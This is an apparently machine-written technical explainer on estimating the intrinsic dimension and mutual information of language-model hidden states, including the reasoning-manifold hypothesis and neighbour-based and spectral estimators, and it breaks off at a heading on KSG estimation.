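# Intrinsic dimension and mutual information as measures of neural network representations

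## Hidden states as points in space, and the reasoning-manifold hypothesis

Researchers compute intrinsic dimension and mutual information from the internal activity of neural networks. While a network processes an input, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states (also activations, or representations). Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per number, so many inputs give a cloud of points. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the points vary locally. Mutual information measures how much knowing a point's position reduces uncertainty about another variable, such as the correct answer to the question the network received. Both statistics predate today's language models, but since 2025 several groups have used them to argue that the hidden states of correct reasoning lie on a curved, low-dimensional surface,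 called a reasoning manifold, within the high-dimensional space.

### From text to hidden states

The language models discussed here are transformers, which receive text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). A lookup table turns each token into a vector of typically 2,000 to 8,000 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which replaces every vector with a new one of the same length. The vector that a layer produces for a token is the hidden state at that layer and position. The five models that Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) study in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so a 20-token passage produces 640 hidden states in each model.

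Each layer mixes information between positions through self-attention, which takes weighted averages over them, and then applies a small network to each position separately. The layer adds the results to the vector that was already there. In models that generate text, attention is restricted so that the state at position t in one layer depends only on the states at positions up to and including t in the layer before, as Schulte and Rügamer (2026) explain in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. In "the cat sat", for example, the state at "cat" can contain information about "the", but it is the same whether the next word is "sat" or "ran". The state at "sat" can contain information about all three words.

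After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model generates its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer, in the same way, so each token of that reasoning also has a hidden state at every layer.

### Four ways to build a point cloud

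A point cloud is a set of hidden states from one layer. Researchers build it in at least four ways, each to answer a different question.

The most common method keeps only the hidden state of each text's last token. Cheng and colleagues draw sets of 10,000 sequences, each 20 words long, and use this state to represent each sequence because no other position has access to the whole sequence and because the model predicts the next token from it. The dimension of the resulting cloud of points measures how richly the model's representations vary from text to text. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) compares clouds from sequences that all end in a full stop with clouds taken at the fourth token from the end, where the word varies. Any spread among the points at the full stop must come from context, whereas some of the spread at the earlier token comes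 from the word itself.

A second method, mean pooling, averages the hidden states over a whole answer. If answer i has Tᵢ tokens, its point at layer l is

zᵢˡ = (1/Tᵢ) (zᵢ,₁ˡ + zᵢ,₂ˡ + … + zᵢ,Tᵢˡ).

Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) use this construction in *REMA*, the paper in which they state the reasoning-manifold hypothesis. Each answer gives one point, so the answers to a set of problems can be compared by comparing their points. Averaging discards the order of the states, so the same states in reverse would give the same point.

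One can also build a point cloud from the tokens of a single text. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) does this for 2,244 documents, using the first 1,024 tokens of each. Each cloud's intrinsic dimension then describes how the tokens of one text relate to each other.

The last construction follows a model as it generates text. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, record the newest position's hidden state at every generation step. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, treats the ordered list of such states in a chain of thought as a trajectory. The aim is to measure how many directions the computation moves in. Some researchers pool trajectories from different problems. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process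 of Large Language Models* (2026) uses at most 30 generated tokens from each of 50 problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions, which gives a cloud of at most 1,500 points. A point's nearest neighbour may belong to the same solution or to a different problem, so the dimension estimate mixes movement within a solution with differences between problems.

Two groups scrambled the order of the words in their texts and found opposite effects, using different clouds. Cheng and colleagues, with last tokens, found that scrambling lowers the intrinsic dimension in the middle layers. Viswanathan and colleagues, with all the tokens of one prompt, found that it raises the peak. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that a last-token cloud gathers texts with little meaning in common, which pushes its dimension up to around 40, so the dimension reflects the variety of the corpus. They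 argue that a single-prompt cloud has a dimension of around 10 because the tokens of a coherent text correlate, and scrambling destroys those correlations. This explanation is plausible, but even if it is incomplete, a phrase like "the intrinsic dimension of layer 15" has no definite meaning unless the cloud is specified.

### Ambient dimension, intrinsic dimension and the manifold hypothesis

Locating a point in a room on a sheet of paper rolled loosely into a scroll takes three coordinates, so the ambient dimension is D = 3. Locating the same point on the sheet itself takes only two, the distance along the sheet and the distance across it. This is the intrinsic dimension, d = 2, and rolling the paper does not change it. No flat plane contains the scroll, however, so a method that searches for flat subspaces, such as principal component analysis, will find that the points spread in three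 directions. In practice, the two kinds of count can differ greatly. For chains of thought about mathematics, Anderson needed a flat subspace of 501 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance, while a local estimate of dimension was roughly 20 to 25.

A manifold is a set that looks like ordinary d-dimensional space close up, but the dimension an observer counts depends on how closely they look. On a scroll of real paper, an observer who examines patches smaller than the paper's thickness will count three dimensions, as will one whose patches are wide enough to take in several turns of the scroll. Patches of intermediate size give two. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about hidden states, where noise has the same effect as thickness, so they look for a range of scales over which the estimate stays roughly constant.

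The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that many high-dimensional datasets in machine learning lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. A photograph with a million pixels has a million coordinates, but nearly all settings of those pixels look like static, and the ones that look like a face vary in a modest number of ways, such as pose and lighting. Schulte and Rügamer note that researchers still dispute the hypothesis, although many think it partly explains the success of deep learning. In a looser version, the data occupy several disconnected manifolds, possibly of different dimensions. For hidden states, the usual evidence is the gap between the intrinsic dimension d and the dimension D of the full space. Cheng and colleagues, for example, obtain intrinsic dimensions on the order of ten in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

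### The other "intrinsic dimension"

Machine learning has a second quantity with the same name, and it concerns the parameters of a network, the adjustable weights that training sets. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) introduced a way to measure it. Instead of training all D parameters, one trains only d numbers, which a fixed random matrix P converts into changes to the full set:

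θ = θ₀ + P θ_d.

The intrinsic dimension of a task for a given network is the smallest d at which training succeeds, where success commonly means reaching 90% of full performance. On a toy problem whose intrinsic dimension can be directly calculated as 10, the sweep over d also gave 10.

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to reasoning in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They train Gemma-3 4B on the same GSM8K problems with 14 different styles of written solution, and for each style they look for the fewest trainable parameters that reach a common accuracy on the training data. They use LoRA, which trains compact corrections to the weight matrices, instead of a random matrix. Answers without reasoning require about 5.2 billion parameters (full-size LoRA corrections can outnumber the weights they correct), short explanations require 3.9 million,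 and solutions written as executable code require 1.5 million. Styles that required fewer parameters also generalised better, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

That result does not bear on whether hidden states lie on a low-dimensional surface. It is a count of parameters, in the millions, that describes a task together with a training procedure, and measuring it requires training a network many times. According to *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes by a Generalized Notion of Co-dimension* (2026), the measured value also depends on the experimenter's choice of error tolerance and optimiser. The dimension of a point cloud describes one layer of a trained network, and measuring it requires no further training. From here on, "intrinsic dimension" means the dimension of a point cloud.

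### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy in bits is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

If the correct answer Y to a multiple-choice question is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, its entropy H(Y) is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify it.

Now suppose that the hidden states at some layer fall into two regions, left and right, and call the region Z. Whenever the answer is A or B the state is on the left, and whenever it is C or D it is on the right. Someone who sees the region still has two equally likely options, so the remaining uncertainty, H(Y|Z), is 1 bit. Mutual information is the reduction:

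I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

Mutual information is symmetric, and Li and colleagues write it as H(Z) − H(Z|Y). In the example, the region has 1 bit of entropy and knowing the answer removes all of it, so the result is again 1 bit. If the state lands in the correct region only three times in four, H(Z|Y) rises to 0.81 bits and the mutual information drops to 0.19 bits. Some papers use natural logarithms and report the result in nats, where 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

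Real hidden states are continuous vectors, and mutual information is hard to estimate from a few thousand of them. The estimate also requires a choice of Y. Li and colleagues use a separate language model to encode the text of the correct answer as a vector. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, feed the correct answer to the model under study and use a substitute measure of dependence to compare the resulting hidden state with the state at each step of the model's own reasoning. In both cases Y comes from outside the model's reasoning. This distinguishes mutual information from the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities, which Viswanathan and colleagues relate to dimension. Next-token entropy measures how undecided the model is, and it can be low even when the model is wrong.

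### The reasoning-manifold hypothesis

Li and colleagues apply the manifold hypothesis to reasoning. They propose that, for a given model, task and layer, the hidden states of correctly reasoned answers form or closely surround a set that is typically low-dimensional. They add that reasoning failures often coincide with hidden states that depart significantly from this set. Because they cannot observe the set directly, they approximate it with the mean-pooled hidden states of correct answers, counting an answer as correct when its final text exactly matches the reference answer.

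Under this definition, each combination of model, task and layer has its own reasoning manifold. Other authors use the phrase more loosely. Ma and colleagues, for example, apply it to the states a model passes through while responding to generic prompts, without separating correct responses from incorrect ones. Low dimension in that setting may well be a property of text generation in general, and it neither supports nor undermines the claim about failures.

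Li and colleagues characterise their clouds with both intrinsic dimension and mutual information. The two are useful together because each can change while the other stays the same. Dimension describes the shape of a cloud, regardless of what its points represent. Randomly reassigning the correct-answer labels among the points leaves the dimension unchanged, but the mutual information between position and label vanishes. Adding random variation to every point in 50 new directions unrelated to the answer raises the dimension without changing the mutual information. A low value of one also implies nothing about the other. For example, a thousand answers spread along a single line carry about 10 bits in one dimension.

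Ma and colleagues' results give some support for using a second measure alongside dimension. Among the models they compare, those with lower-dimensional trajectories did not consistently reason better, and some did worse. They therefore add a quantity called information volume, which they compute from the hidden states alone. Because the calculation doesn't use the answers, information volume is not mutual information and cannot measure how much information the hidden states carry about the answers.

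Intrinsic dimension would support a manifold specific to correct reasoning only if correct answers differed in dimension from wrong ones, or from text that involves no reasoning, in samples of equal size. A value far below 4,096 is not enough, since Cheng and colleagues find such values for ordinary text, and Li and colleagues find them for right and wrong answers alike. Even a difference in dimension would not settle the claim about departures from the manifold. That claim also requires measuring distances, because two sets of points can have the same dimension and still be far apart, like two sheets of paper at opposite ends of a room.

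For mutual information to support the hypothesis, the hidden states of correct reasoning would have to carry more information about the answer than those of failed reasoning, and more than the question already provides. The second condition is needed because a hidden state that only identifies the question also determines the correct answer for anyone with the answer key, even if the model has worked out nothing.

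Qian and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect some link with accuracy. If I is the total information that the sequence of hidden states carries about the answer, they bound the probability of error pₑ from both sides:

[H(Y) − I − H_b(pₑ)] / log₂(n − 1) ≤ pₑ ≤ ½ [H(Y) − I],

where n is the number of possible answers and H_b(pₑ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability pₑ. In the four-option example with 1 bit of information, this puts the error rate between about 19% and 50%. The lower bound holds however the model turns its hidden states into an answer. The upper bound holds for the best possible guess from those states, and a model that carries the information without using it can do worse. High mutual information thus makes correct answers possible, and whether the model exploits it is a separate question.

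## How intrinsic dimension is estimated

Researchers have to estimate the intrinsic dimension of a set of hidden states from the points themselves, because they can't observe the surface the points lie on. Most work on neural networks uses a definition called pointwise dimension, which is based on how quickly the number of points inside a ball grows as its radius increases.

### Pointwise dimension

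Draw a ball of radius r around a point x, and let m(r) be the fraction of the data inside it, also called its mass. If the data lie along a line, doubling the radius doubles m(r). On a sheet it multiplies m(r) by four, in a solid by eight, and in d dimensions by 2ᵈ. The mass of a small ball therefore grows in proportion to rᵈ, and the pointwise dimension is the exponent:

d(x) = lim log m(r) / log r, as r → 0.

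The ball has to be small because only a small piece of a curved surface is nearly flat. Letting r go to zero also reduces the effect of the constant in front of rᵈ to zero, but slowly. For points spread evenly over a sheet of area 1, m(r) = πr², and the quotient is 1.50 at r = 0.1, 1.75 at r = 0.01 and only 1.92 at r = 10⁻⁶. Comparing two radii removes the constant at once. For this sheet, log[m(2r)/m(r)] / log 2 equals 2 at any radius for which the balls stay on the sheet. All the neighbour-based estimators below use comparisons of this kind.

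The limit can't be computed from a finite dataset, because once the ball is smaller than the distance from x to its nearest neighbour, it contains only x. m(r) then stays at 1/n, where n is the number of points, while r keeps shrinking, so the quotient falls to zero. An estimator has to stop at a radius where the ball still holds a few neighbours, on the assumption that m(r) would scale with r in the same way at smaller radii if there were more data.

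Collecting more data helps less and less as d rises. Halving the typical distance between nearest neighbours takes 2ᵈ times as many points, which is 4 times as many when d = 2 but about a million times as many when d = 20. Neighbour-based estimates are too low unless the sample grows exponentially with d, so Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli treat theirs as lower bounds in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

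### Levina–Bickel: the average logarithm of a distance ratio

We can turn ball-filling into an estimator by assuming that the data points are drawn independently and that, near x, the surface is flat and the density of points is constant. The number of points in a ball of radius r around x then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λω_d rᵈ, where λ is the local density and ω_d is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. Both λ and d are unknown, but the ratios of distances from x to its neighbors do not depend on λ.

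Let r₁, r₂, …, r_k be the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours. Given r_k, each of the k − 1 nearer neighbours is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r_k around x. In d dimensions, the chance that a given one lies within a fraction u of that radius is uᵈ, the ratio of the smaller ball's volume to the larger's. The chance that it lies within half the radius is a quarter in two dimensions and about one in a million in 20 dimensions.

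Now take logarithms. If U is the distance to one of these neighbours divided by r_k, then

P(log(1/U) > s) = P(U < e⁻ˢ) = e⁻ᵈˢ,

which is an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The average logarithm of the ratios thus estimates 1/d, and its inverse estimates d:

d̂(x) = (k − 1) / [log(r_k/r₁) + log(r_k/r₂) + … + log(r_k/r_{k−1})].

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, obtained this estimator by finding the d that makes the observed distances most probable. The log-likelihood is (k − 1) log d + (d − 1) Σ log(rᵢ/r_k), plus a constant, and setting its derivative to zero gives the same expression. Schulte and Rügamer show that the estimator converges to the pointwise dimension when the sample size and k both grow without limit and the ratio of k to the sample size goes to zero.

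Suppose that k = 6 and that the ratios of the sixth neighbor's distance to those of the five nearer neighbors are 1.40, 1.25, 1.20, 1.10 and 1.05. Their natural logarithms are 0.336, 0.223, 0.182, 0.095 and 0.049. The mean is about 0.177, so the estimated dimension d̂ is 1/0.177, or about 5.6.

This estimate is too high on average. The mean logarithm is as likely to be slightly too low as slightly too high, but taking its reciprocal magnifies the low errors. For exponential variables, the estimate is too high on average by a factor of exactly (k − 1)/(k − 2), and replacing k − 1 with k − 2 in the numerator removes this bias. The corrected estimate is 4/0.886, or about 4.5. With only five ratios it is still very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 11.6.

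A usable estimate has to combine many points. Levina and Bickel averaged the estimates d̂(x). In a 2005 comment on their paper, David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed averaging the inverses 1/d̂(x) and inverting the result. If d is the same throughout the cloud, this gives the maximum-likelihood estimate from all the ratios together, treating them as independent. They are only roughly independent, because nearby points share neighbours. Averaging the inverses also lets errors cancel before the inversion. Averaging d̂(x) directly inflates the answer by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2) however many points there are, which doubles it at k = 3.

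According to Schulte and Rügamer, the MacKay–Ghahramani average is now the usual choice. Because it averages the inverses of the local estimates, one low-dimensional part of the cloud can make the overall value low. If half the points lie on a two-dimensional piece and half on a 20-dimensional piece, averaging the inverses and inverting the result gives 3.6, whereas an ordinary average gives 11.

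The formula also assumes that the points are drawn independently. This is reasonable for a cloud with one point per text but false for successive hidden states in a single chain of thought, where each step builds on the last, so the formula is less justified there.

### TwoNN and Gride

The density of points is more likely to be constant over a small ball than over a large one. In 2017, Elena Facco and colleagues therefore introduced TwoNN, which uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point. It estimates the dimension from the ratio ρ = r₂/r₁ at each point, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances to the first and second nearest neighbours.

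Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, derives their distribution from volumes. Let V₁ be the volume of the ball that reaches to the first neighbour, and V₂ the volume of the shell between the first neighbour and the second. Under constant density, V₁ and V₂ are independent exponential variables with the same mean. Their ratio R = V₂/V₁ exceeds s with probability 1/(1 + s), whatever the density. Volume grows as the d-th power of distance, so ρᵈ = 1 + R, and therefore

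P(ρ > t) = t⁻ᵈ for t ≥ 1.

The ratios follow a Pareto law, a type of power law. Half of them lie below 2^(1/d), which is 1.15 for d = 5, 1.035 for d = 20 and 1.007 for d = 100. In high dimensions, the estimate therefore depends on differences between nearly equal distances.

One of the two common ways to fit d is maximum likelihood, which gives n divided by the sum of log ρ over all n points. This is the Levina–Bickel formula with k = 2 and the inverses of the per-point estimates averaged. If the five ratios in the example had come from five different points, the estimate would again be 5.6. Averaging the five values of 1/log ρ would give 8.8, mostly because the value for the ratio of 1.05 is 20.5.

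The alternative is to fit a line. If F(ρ) is the fraction of ratios no larger than ρ, the Pareto law implies that

−log(1 − F(ρ)) = d log ρ,

so a plot of the left side against log ρ should be a straight line through the origin with slope d. In the example, F takes the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The last of these puts the largest ratio at infinity, so it has to be left out, and the other four points give a slope of 6.2. The two methods agree as the sample grows, and the plot has the advantage that a departure from the Pareto law is visible as a bend.

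TwoNN uses only each point's two nearest neighbours, so it measures dimension only at the smallest distances in the sample. Gride, which Francesco Denti and colleagues published in 2022, applies the same reasoning to more distant neighbours. It typically starts with the first and second neighbours, which reproduces TwoNN, then uses the second and fourth, and so on up to the 32nd and 64th. Doubling the number of neighbours multiplies the radius by about 2^(1/d), so each pair yields an estimate of the dimension d. More exactly, if r_a and r_b are the distances to a point's a-th and b-th neighbours, (r_a/r_b)ᵈ follows a beta distribution with parameters a and b − a, and a numerical search finds the d that best fits the observed ratios.

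Levina–Bickel with k = 64 also extends to the 64th neighbour, but it averages over all the nearer neighbours too. Gride's (32, 64) estimate uses none of the 31 nearest neighbours, so comparing it with Gride estimates at other ranges can show whether the dimension changes with distance. Schulte and Rügamer plot all six Gride estimates for each layer and also average them, while Cheng and colleagues look for a range of distances over which the estimate is steady.

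### Choices that change the estimate

An estimate of intrinsic dimension depends on settings that papers often mention only in an appendix. Binnie, Harvey and colleagues (2025) say in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that there are many estimators but little guidance on using them reliably.

**The number of neighbours.** At a single point, the random error of the Levina–Bickel estimate is roughly 1/√k of its value, where k is the number of neighbours used, or about a quarter for k = 20. A larger k reduces this error but requires the surface to be flat and the density constant over a larger ball. More balls also extend past the edge of the data cloud, where there are no points, so the count of neighbours grows more slowly than rᵈ and the estimate drops. In high dimensions, most of the volume is near the edge. For a 20-dimensional ball, 88% of it lies in the outer tenth of the radius.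 This is one reason neighbour-based estimates are too low when d is large. Only tests on data of known dimension can establish how much too low they are.

The estimated dimension depends on the distances over which it is measured. At short distances, even a little noise can dominate. Independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 4,096 coordinates separates two otherwise identical points by about 0.01 × √(2 × 4,096), or 0.9. When points are closer than that along the surface, noise largely determines which ones are neighbours, and the estimate rises towards the dimension of the noise. At long distances, the curvature of the surface distorts the estimate.

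The number of points also sets the scale of the measurement, because nearest neighbours are farther apart in a sparser sample. TwoNN may give different estimates for 500 and 10,000 hidden states from the same layer for this reason alone. This matters when comparing correct and wrong answers, because one group is usually larger.

The standard TwoNN procedure discards the largest tenth of the ratios before fitting, because very large ratios tend to come from outliers and sparse regions where constant density is a poor approximation. This is safe with the line fit if F is calculated from the whole sample first, since removing the top points then leaves the others where they were. But applying the maximum-likelihood formula to the remaining nine tenths inflates d by about a third, even on data that fit the model perfectly. In the five-ratio example, dropping 1.40 raises the estimate from 5.6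 to 7.3.

**Duplicate points.** If two points coincide, r₁ is zero and the ratio is infinite or undefined. Near-duplicates can produce very large ratios, which lower the estimate. Adding a single ratio of 1,000 to the five in the example reduces the likelihood estimate from 5.6 to 0.8. Duplicates are common in text data. Before the first layer, all texts that end in the same token have the same last-token vector, unless the model adds information about position at that stage. Exact copies are easy to remove, but repeated boilerplate and lightly edited versions of the same text leave clusters of near-copies, and the researcher has to decide whether those belong in the sample.

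Multiplying every coordinate by the same constant does not change the estimate, because the constant cancels in the ratios of distances. Stretching some coordinates more than others does not change the true dimension, but it can change the estimate by changing which points are neighbours. Dividing each hidden state by its length removes variation in length, which usually lowers the dimension by one.

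Cosine distance is the most misleading case. Many software libraries define it as 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between two vectors. For small angles this is about θ²/2. Each ratio of distances is then the square of the corresponding ratio of angles, so its logarithm doubles and the estimated dimension is half what the angle itself would give. Squared Euclidean distance also halves the estimate, so the 5.6 in the example would become 2.8.

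### Linear and global measures

A different family of measures ignores neighbours and describes how the variance of the whole cloud spreads over straight directions. Subtract the mean from the hidden states and compute their covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D are the variances along D perpendicular directions, the principal components. Researchers summarise the list in several ways:

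- **Principal-component dimension** is the smallest number of components whose variances add up to a chosen share of the total, usually 95%.
- **Participation ratio** is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². It equals 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and D if it is equal in all directions.
- **Spectral entropy**, or von Neumann entropy, treats the shares pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλⱼ as if they were probabilities and takes their entropy, S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Its exponential, eˢ, can be read as a number of directions.
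- **Effective rank** is the exponential of the same entropy computed from the singular values σᵢ of the data matrix, which are proportional to √λᵢ. Some papers use the eigenvalues and keep the name.

Spectral entropy depends only on the variances, so two clouds with very different distributions can have the same value. It is not the same quantity as the entropy H(Z) in the definition of mutual information. It can also be computed from the n × n matrix of inner products between the points, since that matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, up to a constant factor.

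Two artificial examples show how far these measures can diverge. The first is a cloud of points that varies in 101 perpendicular directions, with a variance of 90 in one direction and 0.1 in each of the other 100. The second is a curve in 100 dimensions with coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 50t and sin 50t, as t runs from 0 to 2π. A single number, t, locates any point on the curve, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. However, all 100 coordinates have the same variance and no two are correlated, so the variance is the same in every direction.

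| Measure | Lopsided cloud | Winding curve |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 101 | 1 |
| Principal components for 95% of variance | 51 | 95 |
| Participation ratio | 1.2 | 100 |
| Exponential of spectral entropy | 2.2 | 100 |
| Effective rank (singular values) | 59 | 100 |

The global measures disagree for the lopsided cloud because they give different weight to the 100 weak directions. The participation ratio squares the variances, so one dominant direction almost determines it. The effective rank takes their square roots, which gives the weak directions more weight. Readers therefore need the formula to interpret a statement that some layer has "an effective dimension of 59".

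On the winding curve, the global measures agree with each other but overestimate the number of local directions by a factor of about 100. Their values do correctly indicate that no flat subspace of much lower dimension contains the curve. A neighbour-based estimate counts local directions more accurately if the points are close enough together. With 1,000 random values of t, a typical point has its first two neighbours at distances of about 0.7 and 1.3, where the curve is nearly straight, and TwoNN gives approximately 1. But the curve winds so much that most pairs of points are roughly 10 apart, so the 32nd and 64th neighbours are at about 9.7 and 9.9, and Gride's (32, 64) estimate is roughly 30. The estimated dimension therefore depends on the scale, and the Gride estimate alone would not reveal that the points are locally one-dimensional.

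Curvature makes a global measure larger than a local one, as in Anderson's chains of thought. Uneven variance has the opposite effect. Salvatore and colleagues apply both kinds of measure to photographs of a single class of object, such as cats, from the CIFAR-10 image collection. The participation ratio is about 10, while TwoNN gives about 20. This is probably because a few directions, such as overall brightness, hold most of the variance, which lowers the participation ratio, as in the lopsided cloud. A participation ratio below the local estimate is therefore not evidence that the data are flat.

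Sample size also affects the global measures, though less severely than it affects the neighbour-based ones. A centred cloud of n points spans at most n − 1 directions, so the participation ratio of 100 answers cannot exceed 99. Estimates can be too low even when the true value is well below this limit. For the winding curve, 1,000 points give a participation ratio of about 91 instead of 100.

Forgetting to subtract the mean does more harm. Hadfield examines the vectors in the lookup table of BERT, an early language model, and finds that they have an average length of 1.41 and share a component of length 0.94. If the mean were not subtracted, this component would account for over 40% of the total sum of squares, and the participation ratio could not exceed about 5 even if the remaining part of each vector varied evenly in all 768 dimensions.

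Some methods combine the two approaches by finding the principal components of a small neighbourhood rather than the whole cloud. Binnie and colleagues class these as tangential estimators, because they find the flat space that touches the surface at a point. Since k neighbours can reveal at most k directions, these methods need many neighbours in the thousands of dimensions of a hidden state. The neighbourhood then has to be wide, which brings back the problems of scale.

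### The Patnaik–Pearson dimension

Hadfield proposes a global measure that draws on TwoNN and on earlier work about the eigenvalues of networks' weight matrices. Hadfield also notes that TwoNN gives values that are too low on synthetic data of known dimension. The Patnaik–Pearson dimension has the form of the participation ratio, with singular values in place of variances:

PP = (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ².

PP doesn't require close neighbours, so it doesn't need an exponentially large sample. If points fill a 100-dimensional ball evenly, all 100 singular values are equal and PP is 100, given enough points to estimate the singular values well. For the lopsided cloud above, PP is 16.9, between the participation ratio and the effective rank. If the singular values are spread uniformly between zero and some maximum, PP is about 75% of the number of directions, while the participation ratio is about 56%.

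Hadfield reaches the formula through TwoNN. If the cloud is Gaussian, with standard deviation σᵢ in direction i, the squared distance between two random points is a weighted sum of squared normal variables. In 1949 the statistician P. B. Patnaik approximated such sums by a rescaled chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom, where ν is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. (Egon Pearson later refined the approximation, hence the name.) Under this approximation, the chance that two points lie within a small distance r grows as r^ν, as it would in a space of dimension ν. The typical ratio of second to first neighbour distances is therefore 2^(1/ν), and TwoNN should give about ν.

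The derivation has two gaps. First, the weights in the squared distance are the variances σᵢ², so the argument leads to the ordinary participation ratio, but Hadfield's definition has σᵢ in place of σᵢ². Second, the approximation is least reliable at the short distances TwoNN uses. Patnaik's method matches the mean and variance of the squared distances, but nearest neighbours come from the extreme lower end of their distribution. There, for a Gaussian cloud that varies in D directions, the probability that a point lies within distance r grows as rᴰ, however unequal the variances are. With enough data, TwoNN's estimate therefore approaches D rather than ν.

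In Hadfield's example of 1,000 points in a plane, TwoNN gives 1.94, close to the true dimension of 2, while PP gives 1.51 because the points spread further in one direction than the other. Hadfield therefore describes PP as a global measure and TwoNN as a local one, but leaves open which distributions PP estimates correctly. Eng-Jon Ong and colleagues have proved that their 2026 neighbour-based estimator, L2N2, converges to the true dimension for any data distribution.

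Curvature is the more serious limitation for a reasoning manifold. The winding curve is one-dimensional, but it has 100 equal singular values, so its Patnaik–Pearson dimension is 100, the same as its participation ratio. The measure makes up for a shortage of close neighbours only when the point cloud is nearly flat, and the hypothesis concerns curved surfaces.

PP also depends on sample size. When Hadfield increases the sample from 100 to 10,000 vectors, all drawn from the same BERT lookup table, PP rises from 11% to 85% of the 768 available dimensions.

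## How mutual information is estimated from activations

Intrinsic dimension depends only on how points lie relative to one another. Mutual information also depends on how probable each point is, both alone and paired with its answer. For a hidden state Z and an answer Y, the general definition is

I(Z;Y) = average of log [p(z,y) / (p(z) p(y))],

where p(z,y) is the probability density of the pair, and p(z) and p(y) are the densities of each part alone. The ratio compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur if Z and Y were independent. Under independence the ratio is 1 everywhere, so its logarithm and the mutual information are both zero.

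Researchers can't compute this average for a hidden state because they don't know the densities. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues explain in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (2018) that exact calculation is feasible only when the variables are discrete or their distribution belongs to one of a few known families. A thousand answers give a thousand different vectors, so researchers can't estimate p(z) by counting repeats. Assuming a Gaussian distribution doesn't help either. It gives a simple formula for two single numbers with correlation r, I = −½ log(1 − r²), but the formula for vectors needs the determinants of covariance matrices. The covariance matrix of a 4,096-number hidden state has 8.4 million distinct entries, and when it is estimated from only 1,000 answers its determinant is zero, which leaves the formula undefined.

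### Turning the answer into a variable

Before choosing an estimator, a researcher has to decide what Y is. The simplest choice is a class label, such as A, B, C or D. Mutual information then can't exceed the entropy of the label, which is 2 bits for four equally common options and 1 bit for a yes-or-no question. Labels work less well for mathematics problems, where the answer might be "18" or "3√2" and most answers occur only a few times.

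Li and colleagues avoid this problem by using a text embedding of the answer as Y. They compute it with Sentence-BERT, a separate language model that gives nearby vectors to sentences with similar meanings, so Y is the same for every model under study. Mutual information does not change under a one-to-one recoding of either variable, but most estimators use distances, so the estimate depends partly on how the encoder arranges short strings of digits. It may not, for example, place "18" closer to "19" than to "81".

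A third option, which Qian and colleagues choose, is the model's own last-layer hidden state for the answer. Y then changes from model to model, so two models may differ in mutual information because of how they represent answers rather than how they reason. The two vectors also come from the same layer of the same network and can share features that have nothing to do with correctness. In a geometry problem, both the reasoning and the answer may involve angles, even if the reasoning is wrong. Repeating the measurement with an incorrect answer of the same type would show how much of the dependence is unrelated to correctness.

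With all three encodings, each question gives one pair (z, y) for a given layer and position. Mutual information describes how z and y vary together over many pairs, so it is not defined for a single pair.

### Binning

The oldest approach divides the space of each variable into cells, called bins, and counts. If a fraction p(i) of the hidden states falls in bin i, a fraction p(j) of the answers falls in bin j, and a fraction p(i,j) of the pairs falls in both, the estimate is

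I ≈ Σ p(i,j) log [p(i,j) / (p(i) p(j))].

With unlimited data and smooth densities, the binned estimate converges to the true value as the bins shrink. With limited data, the bin size largely determines the result. Suppose 1,000 hidden states have four equally common labels that are unrelated to the states, so the true mutual information is zero. If every state has its own bin, the bin identifies the label perfectly and the estimate is 2 bits. With two states per bin, the estimate is about 1.25 bits, because one bin in four contains two identical labels by chance and the others narrow the label down to two options. Ten states per bin give about 0.25 bits. A single bin for all the states gives zero, and would do so even if the labels and states were strongly related.

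Hidden states have so many coordinates that binning them inevitably leaves few samples in each bin. Splitting the range of each of 4,096 coordinates in two creates 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ bins, a number with more than 1,200 digits, so nearly every state will probably be alone in its bin.

Adapting the bins to the data helps only partly. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, used bins that each held the same number of points and tested them on a three-valued label paired with a single continuous number. With 10,000 points, the best bin size was about 100 points for one distribution and about 600 for another, although the label frequencies were the same. There was no simple way to tell from the data which size to use. *Information Propagation and Encoding in Solids* (2026) notes that many adaptive schemes exist and that it isn't clear which has the least bias.

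### KSG: counting neighbours

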